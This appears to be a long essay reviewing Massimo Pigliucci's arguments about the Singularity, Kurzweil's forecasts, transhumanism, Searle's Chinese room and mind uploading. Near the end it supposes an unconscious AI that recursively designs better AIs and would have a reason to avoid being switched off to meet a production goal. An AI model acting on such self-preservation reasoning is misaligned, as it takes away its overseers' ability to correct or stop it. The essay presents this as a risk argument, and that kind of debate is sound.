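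Others have drawn different conclusions from the same lack of evidence for alien civilizations. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines will never become conscious, because conscious machines would already have colonized the galaxy. We cannot determine from this lack of evidence which of these explanations is correct.

Pigliucci's paradox is also weak evidence about what may happen on Earth. An intelligence explosion could completely change human life, or end it, without being visible from the nearest star. The paradox is an argument against cosmic expansion. Even if all its premises were true of civilizations that expand, it would not refute Good's argument or Chalmers' version of it.

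### The silliest person in the room

Several readers complained that Pigliucci had chosen the easiest target. One of them, Luke, pointed out that Chalmers finds an intelligence explosion plausible and has little to say about Kurzweil's accelerating change. Another praised the post but said it refuted only "the silliest person in the room." This reader suspected that the argument for an explosion was also wrong but could not find the mistake, and wanted Pigliucci to look for it.

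Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the room. Another reader supported him, recalling that in three years at his college the only faculty debate had been about Kurzweil's book. Pigliucci added that Chalmers cites Kurzweil often, and said he did not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change. He was right that machine intelligence would accelerate during an explosion, but technology as a whole need not have accelerated beforehand. Somebody could still build a machine that was good at designing machines after centuries of steady progress, or even a slowdown.

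A reader, Alex SL, raised a stronger objection than most of those in the post. Kurzweil writes that if scientists became a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. The speed alone accounts for this, because a million hours is 114 years. Alex SL replied that scientists and engineers also have to run experiments and build prototypes, which faster thinking does not speed up a million times. Cotra's estimates of AI's effect on research, made fifteen years later, allow for the same bottleneck.

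### Do we need transhumanism?

Pigliucci had already argued about limits to growth with Kyle Munkittrick in July 2009. Munkittrick was with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. He called aging a horror, said that technology improves exponentially, and thought it could support a longer-lived population. Pigliucci replied in an article on Science 2.0 that exponential improvement must eventually hit the limits of a finite world, and that thermodynamics makes aging and death inevitable.

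Munkittrick (2009), in *Is Anti-Aging a Moral Good, continued*, asked why technology could not keep improving, and said that even if it couldn't, it might improve enough to solve the problem before it stopped. The second argument is better, because a limit helps a forecaster only if he knows roughly where it is, and Pigliucci gave no estimate. Kurzweil's answer, in Edge's *The Singularity*, is that when flat chips run out of room, engineers will build computers in three dimensions. Munkittrick was also right about thermodynamics. Disorder has to increase in a closed system, but a living body takes in energy that comes ultimately from the Sun and can use some of it for repairs.

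In September 2010 Pigliucci and Galef discussed transhumanism on episode 17 of their podcast. Galef recalled in a post soon afterward that Pigliucci had asked whether transhumanism was more than the idea of using technology to improve the human condition, which seemed uncontroversial. She answered that influential people oppose the aim itself. Leon Kass, who had chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, suggested that flowers may be beautiful because they soon wither. William Hurlbut, another member of the council, called a preoccupation with anti-aging technology "unmanly."

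Pigliucci replied on 4 October with six objections:

- People will pursue these technologies without a movement, because they want to avoid disease and death at almost any cost.
- Futurists are almost always wrong and have no influence on the technology that actually arrives.
- Humanity already mismanages the environment and the economy, so it should be careful about irreversible changes to its genes.
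- A privileged few might control the benefits, or use them to exploit other people.
- Money and scientists would do more good fighting famine and diseases that doctors already know how to eradicate.
- People who lived forever and kept having children would soon overcrowd the planet.

The first objection undermines some of the others. If radical changes to human bodies are coming anyway, so are unequal access and irreversible mistakes, and somebody ought to prepare for them. One reader suggested that a movement might be well placed to do that. Galef's examples also show why some people might want to argue for the aim in public, though she doesn't show that a movement would bring the technology sooner. The objections about access and priorities are reasonable, but they concern how to develop the technology and how much to spend on it, not whether it will work.

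Pigliucci thought overpopulation would cause a planetary collapse in "a very short number of years," but the numbers don't support him. Dougan gives 132 million births worldwide in 2025. If births stayed at that level and nobody died, adding 8 billion people, roughly the present population, would take about sixty years. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and all the generations together would never exceed twice the first. People who lived forever would have to have fewer children, but they could still have some.

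In the 2011 post, he also said that Kurzweil's promise of living as long as we want shows why some people call belief in the Singularity a secular religion. He joked that even the Seventh Day Adventists had learned not to make predictions that could fail in their own lifetimes. In the comments he called believers "a bunch of narcissuses who desperately want to be immortal," but then conceded that nobody could claim they were all selfish. One reader described a man who gave most of his money to the Singularity Institute even though he thought it had a 90% chance of failing, which does not sound like a selfish attempt to become immortal. In any case, forecasters' records are a better guide than their motives to whether they are right.

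### Kurzweil's forecasts

Marcott, in *Prediction*, reports that Kurzweil told a TED conference in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. They would be small enough to be built into clothing and furniture, and they would write images directly onto the retina. Pigliucci cited this as a typical failure. The reader who defended Kurzweil called the forecast largely correct, because people clipped iPods to their shirts and the military used retinal displays.

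John Rennie, whose critique Pigliucci cited, had addressed this kind of defense in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. The forecast that computers would disappear was false if taken literally. If "disappear" only means that people will carry small devices, it was hardly a forecast, since the BlackBerry smartphone had come out in 2002, before Kurzweil gave his talk.

Kurzweil's 2005 chapter contains other predictions that are easier to check. The biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight, and Kurzweil said that such drugs would be available in five to ten. They were not, and the obesity drugs that later became popular work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil also expected nanotechnology in the 2020s to make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and there is no sign of that yet. A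 commenter on LessWrong's *assessing kurzweil the results* thought that Kurzweil generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation. However, the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted these successes just by extending trends, the method Kurzweil recommends.

Kurzweil's forecast for AI looks much better now than it did in 2011. In the chapter he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can do. Two founders of DeepMind now give similar dates, though both work for a company that sells AI and could be too optimistic. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected a system with the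 full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reported Legg's estimate, though "minimal" AGI is a lower bar than Kurzweil's.

In the comments in 2011, Pigliucci wrote that he shared the fears of pessimistic transhumanists but seriously doubted that "we are anywhere near the problem actually becoming a problem," and he thought that health care, poverty and war should come first. Kurzweil's forecast has held up better than Pigliucci's.

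Kurzweil may still have been right partly for the wrong reasons. He expected researchers to use brain scans to work out how every region of the brain functions and then reproduce it in software, with good models ready by the mid-2020s. Neuroscientists are still far from understanding the brain that well. Today's AI systems instead learned from enormous quantities of text and other data, which required the cheap computing power that Kurzweil did foresee.

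The 2045 date is much more speculative. Kurzweil says that by then people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In the chapter, he expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to make this possible. Human-level AI in 2029 would not make that likely on its own. Unless AI greatly speeds up the work, the merger would also require rapid progress in biology and nanotechnology, where Kurzweil's predictions have tended to be too early.

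## Intelligence, consciousness and computation: the debate with Yudkowsky and the case against uploading

Kurzweil's idea that people will merge with machines assumes that a human mind could continue in something other than a brain. Pigliucci doubted this because he thought running the right program is not enough to produce a mind. The opposite view, which philosophers call strong AI, is that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and not just imitate one. Pigliucci argued against strong AI in a 2010 debate with Yudkowsky, on his blog and podcast in 2013 and 2014, and in his book chapter on mind uploading.

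### Sugar and arithmetic

Yudkowsky opened the Bloggingheads debate by distinguishing three meanings of "Singularity," and the conversation soon turned to what counts as intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that can solve problems across a wide enough range of subjects is intelligent by definition. Pigliucci answered that such a machine might only be simulating intelligence. He argued that the only kind of intelligence we know, in humans and to a lesser extent other animals, comes with consciousness, and asked whether a computer could be conscious.

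His main argument was an analogy with photosynthesis. Scientists understand photosynthesis well and can simulate its chemical reactions on a computer, but the simulation makes no sugar. Pigliucci said that photosynthesis depends on chemicals that work in a certain way as well as on the logical structure of the process. He thought the same was probably true of consciousness. Disagreeable Me, a pseudonymous blogger who defends strong AI, quotes the argument from the transcript that MIRI announced in 2013.

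Yudkowsky replied that simulated arithmetic is real arithmetic, and that intelligence is like arithmetic. If a program simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, its answer of 42 is as useful as the calculator's, whereas simulated sugar feeds nobody. The blogger Disagreeable Me compared the output of a brain to a novel, which is the same novel in paperback or as an audiobook. Pigliucci objected that brains also produce physical chemicals. Disagreeable Me answered that an electronic replacement could do the work of those chemicals in another way, as long as it processed the same information.

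Yudkowsky's reply succeeds for intelligence, at least in his sense of the word. If a simulated mathematician produces a valid proof, the theorem is proved. The reply is weaker for consciousness, because nobody can take consciousness out of the computer and check it like a proof. Some viewers objected that Yudkowsky was begging the question, since he and Pigliucci disagreed about whether consciousness is like arithmetic or like sugar. Pigliucci's analogy has the same fault, because it supports his view only if we already know that consciousness is like sugar.

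Disagreeable Me argues that if a brain could do all its work without consciousness, evolution would have had no need to produce consciousness, so the two are probably inseparable. A commenter replied that evolution produces many side effects. The color of blood is an example. Human blood is red because it carries oxygen with iron, while octopus blood is blue because it uses copper. The color does nothing useful, and it depends on the material even though both kinds of blood do the same job. Consciousness might depend on the brain's chemistry in the same way. Disagreeable Me thinks consciousness is too special to be an accident, but offers an intuition rather than evidence for this.

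Viewers also complained that Pigliucci conflated intelligence with consciousness. This was a serious mistake in a debate about the Singularity, because the case for an intelligence explosion depends on what machines can do. Richard, a reader of Disagreeable Me's post, pointed out that a computer that can do whatever a brain does can also design AI systems, whether or not it is conscious. Disagreeable Me thought that Pigliucci was agnostic about whether a computer could behave like a human brain, and that he therefore had little to say about the Singularity.

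### Would a machine change its goals?

Pigliucci also suggested in the debate that an intelligent machine might examine its own goals and decide to change them. If he was right, a machine built to make paperclips might conclude that paperclips aren't worth destroying humanity for. Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill answers this, because a machine would judge the change by the goals it already had.

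People do change their goals. Someone may give up an ambition after seeing what it does to their family, but only because they already cared about the family. A machine with conflicting goals, or one unsure what its goals should be, might also revise them. But nothing guarantees that the new goals would be good for people unless the machine already valued something that favored them.

### The Chinese room

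In July 2013, Pigliucci made a broader case against the computational theory of mind. In its classical form, the theory treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' form (syntax), not their meaning (semantics). Pigliucci thought the philosopher John Searle had shown in 1980 why this account cannot be complete.

Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses a rulebook to find which characters to write in reply. His answers are so good that the room seems to understand Chinese, but he understands none of it. Since a computer also just follows rules for symbols, Searle concluded that no program is enough for understanding. Pigliucci agreed that "you don't get semantics out of simple syntax, period." He shared Searle's view, called biological naturalism, that consciousness comes from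 the biology of the brain, though he did not think that only humans could think or that thinking was magical.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head without understanding Chinese. A commenter on Pigliucci's post made a better argument by imagining the room filled with single-celled organisms that pass electrical impulses to one another. None of them is conscious or knows Chinese, but the same is true of the cells in a Chinese speaker's brain, so a lack of understanding in the parts cannot show that the whole lacks it. Searle could say that neurons have powers that a rulebook lacks, but then his argument depends on those powers, and neither he nor Pigliucci could say what they are.

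Pigliucci offered IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as further proof that Searle was right, because questions that required a subtle grasp of human culture could stump it. But Searle's room answers every question well and still understands nothing, so how well a machine answers neither confirms nor refutes Searle's argument. Language models now answer many questions of the kind Pigliucci had in mind.

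Another commenter complained that the post considered only one computational theory. Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple units, which learn by adjusting the strength of their connections and need no explicit rules about symbols. Recent AI systems are networks of this general kind, so Pigliucci had some reason to warn researchers against treating the mind as a rule-following symbol processor. But the networks run on digital computers, and the man in Searle's Chinese room could do their arithmetic by hand, given enough time. If Searle is right, the networks don't understand anything either, however capable they are.

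### What computers can compute

Pigliucci also relied on Jerry Fodor, one of the founders of the computational theory, who later denied that it was "a very large part of the truth" about the mind. Fodor distinguished modular processes, which use a narrow range of information, from global ones, which may draw on anything a person knows. Recognizing a spoken word is modular, while working out the consequences of a bridge closure is global, because the closure could affect a dinner, a delivery or the price of a house. Fodor thought only modular processes were computational in any strong sense.

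The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, the think tank Munkittrick belonged to, called Pigliucci's use of Fodor little more than an appeal to authority. Pigliucci gave no details of Fodor's argument and did not mention that the psychologist Steven Pinker had answered it. Neural networks now provide more direct evidence against it. They can pick out the relevant facts in long documents and large codebases, which is at least part of what Fodor thought computation could not explain, though they may not do it the way people do.

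A week after the post on Searle, Pigliucci took up the claim that mathematics had already proved the computational theory. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by mechanically following rules. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers had taken Turing's work to show the stronger claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can.

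Pigliucci, following the Turing scholar Jack Copeland, explained that the Church-Turing thesis does not show that a Turing machine can compute everything the brain can. The "computers" Turing wrote about were people who did calculations, and physical objects may not share their limits. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Theorists have described "hypercomputers" that could solve such problems, and the thesis does not rule out that the brain is one.

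Pigliucci was right about this, and Disagreeable Me accepts that Copeland is technically correct. The best reply, which a reader made in the comments, is that physicists have found no law that a computer cannot simulate as precisely as anyone likes. Hypercomputers need something like infinite memory or a device that supplies the answers. Nor has anyone shown that people can solve a problem that computers provably can't. So a computer could probably reproduce the brain's behavior, though no theorem guarantees it. Even then, Pigliucci could say that the result was only a simulation, like a computer model of photosynthesis, which makes no sugar.

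Pigliucci also examined the idea that every physical object computes. In its extreme version, a bucket of water runs every possible program, because its molecules move in so many ways that some interpretation will match their movements to each program's steps. A commenter on the July post had applied this to the sand of the Sahara, saying that if computation is enough for a mind, the desert must contain a huge number of conscious minds. But anyone matching the sand to a program would first have to work out the program's steps, so the interpreter would be doing the computing. A real computer would also have given a different answer to a different question. Pigliucci rejected the extreme version, which he thought relied on a very weak account of computation.

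### O'Brien and the Turing test

These arguments depend on what "computation" means, which Pigliucci and Galef discussed with Gerard O'Brien on podcast 95 in October 2013. According to Rationally Speaking, they covered what the computational theory implies about consciousness, intelligence and uploading. Danaher recommends the episode for its broader definitions of computation. O'Brien has argued in his own work that the brain is an analog computer, whose internal states resemble what they represent, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. His position is between Pigliucci's and Yudkowsky's, since it accepts that the brain computes but makes the brain's physical structure part of the explanation.

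Danaher thinks a broad definition like this defends the theory against Pigliucci's point about Turing machines. The theory is then only the claim that some mechanism could do what the mind does by representing and processing information. He admits that this comes close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of.

On podcast 113, in July 2014, the hosts discussed a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which many newspapers had reported as passing the Turing test. Play Podcasts describes the episode as a debate between them about what it would mean for an AI to be conscious and how anyone could tell. Pigliucci had said the year before that he expected a computer to pass the test eventually, but that this would show only that a machine could imitate a person's outward behavior.

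That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of consciousness. We judge other people to be conscious partly by their behavior, but also because their brains are like ours. A chatbot that learned from human writing may talk about feelings only because people do. The test is more useful for intelligence, although Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old boy writing in a foreign language, which gave it an excuse for poor answers.

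### Uploading a mind

In *Mind uploading*, Pigliucci (2014) applied these arguments to Chalmers' *Uploading*, a chapter in the same book. Chalmers distinguished three methods of uploading. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to map it, then builds a working model on a computer. Nondestructive uploading builds the model but leaves the brain intact. Gradual uploading replaces the brain's parts with artificial ones, one by one. Danaher reviewed the exchange in two articles. In the first, on IEET, he separated the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether a conscious upload would be the same person.

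Chalmers thinks it would be conscious. He accepts functionalism and therefore substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could run on different materials. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal as the neurons did, so your behavior never changes. If you are not conscious at the end, your consciousness must have either stopped suddenly or faded. If it stopped suddenly, then replacing a single neuron ended it, or even a single molecule if the surgeons worked in small enough steps. If it faded, you might lose the experience of color while sincerely saying that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that you would remain conscious.

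Danaher suspects that the argument against fading already assumes functionalism. A biological naturalist would expect you to keep saying that everything looked normal, because the silicon parts control your speech just as the neurons did. But the case is still a problem for Pigliucci, because he would have to accept that people could be completely wrong about their own present experience.

Pigliucci questioned whether silicon neurons were possible at all. Neurons grow, form connections, and release and respond to chemicals, and not every material can do these things. He compared consciousness to life, which on Earth depends on carbon chemistry. Silicon seemed to him the only plausible alternative basis for life. He said that whether silicon neurons would work as well as ours was a question for experiment.

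Danaher found this more convincing than the arguments about computation. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they can see from the outside everything a heart has to do. With consciousness, we don't know which details of the brain matter. If engineers copied all of them, they would have built another biological brain, and if they left some out, they might lose something essential. That is a good reason to doubt any particular upload, but it doesn't show that uploading is impossible, since something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it.

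Pigliucci also said that separating consciousness from its biological material is a form of dualism, the belief that the mind is distinct from the body. SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) replied that the only dualism here is the ordinary distinction between software and hardware. This seems right, since functionalists believe that more than one kind of matter could support a mind, not that a mind could exist without matter.

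### The copy and the original

Pigliucci argued that an upload would not be you, even if it were conscious. Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and creates a digital Dave. The biological Dave is still there, so the digital one seems to be a copy. Now suppose the scan destroys Dave's brain. The digital Dave is the same as before, so it must still be a copy, and the original is dead. Pigliucci concluded that destructive uploading is suicide, or murder if someone else does it. He thought that Captain Kirk likewise dies every time he uses the transporter in *Star Trek*.

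Danaher pointed out that Chalmers had already made the same argument about both kinds of uploading. Chalmers' hope of survival rested on gradual uploading, which Pigliucci's chapter ignores. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain at a time over several years. If he survives each step, then

Dave₀ = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀,

and the man with the fully artificial brain is Dave. On this question, Danaher gave the points to Chalmers, though he did not think that Chalmers had proved his case.

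The argument isn't conclusive, because a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to a great change, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Pigliucci could say that Dave gradually ceases to exist. But then survival is a matter of degree, and his choice between living and dying, which he offers for destructive uploading, no longer covers every case. Chalmers also imagines speeding up the replacement until it takes only minutes. Pigliucci would have to explain why that differs from destructive uploading, or say that both kill Dave.

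A reader of the SelfAwarePatterns post rejected the idea that there must be an original and a copy. In his view, a person who uploads nondestructively has two futures, like a river that forks, and neither branch is more the original than the other. Destructive uploading leaves only one branch. This view is consistent, but the biological Dave would have to accept his own death because another branch continues, and few people would find that comforting. SelfAwarePatterns, taking a more practical view, would not want to give up a healthy brain but would probably accept uploading on his deathbed, when the alternative was to leave nothing behind.

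### A machine that feels nothing

Suppose Pigliucci is right that no computer will ever be conscious, and a company builds an AI that can plan, write software and run experiments but feels nothing. The company asks it to design a better AI, and it does. That AI then designs an even better one. None of these steps requires consciousness, so Chalmers' argument for an intelligence explosion is unaffected.

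The danger also remains whether or not the machine can feel fear or ambition. A chess program will give up its queen to win even though it doesn't enjoy winning. Similarly, if the company tells the machine to produce as many chips as possible, the machine has a reason to avoid being switched off.

If computers could not have experiences, other claims about the Singularity would fail. Uploading could not save anyone's life, because an upload would be at most a convincing imitation of the dead person. Kurzweil's universe would fill with computers but would never "wake up" in the sense of experiencing anything. People could switch off an intelligent machine without harming it. If such machines replaced humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything, which would make the outcome Yudkowsky fears even worse.

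Pigliucci could avoid these conclusions only by showing that a machine without consciousness must lack some ability needed to cause an explosion or pose a risk. Fodor's global reasoning was the best candidate, but machines have since become much better at it. Pigliucci also came to rely less on such limits. In 2009 he took the slow progress of AI as a sign that human intelligence might not be algorithmic. By 2013 he expected a computer to pass the Turing test and denied only that this would prove it had a mind like ours. His later position is easier to defend, but by adopting it he gave up much of his case against Chalmers' explosion.
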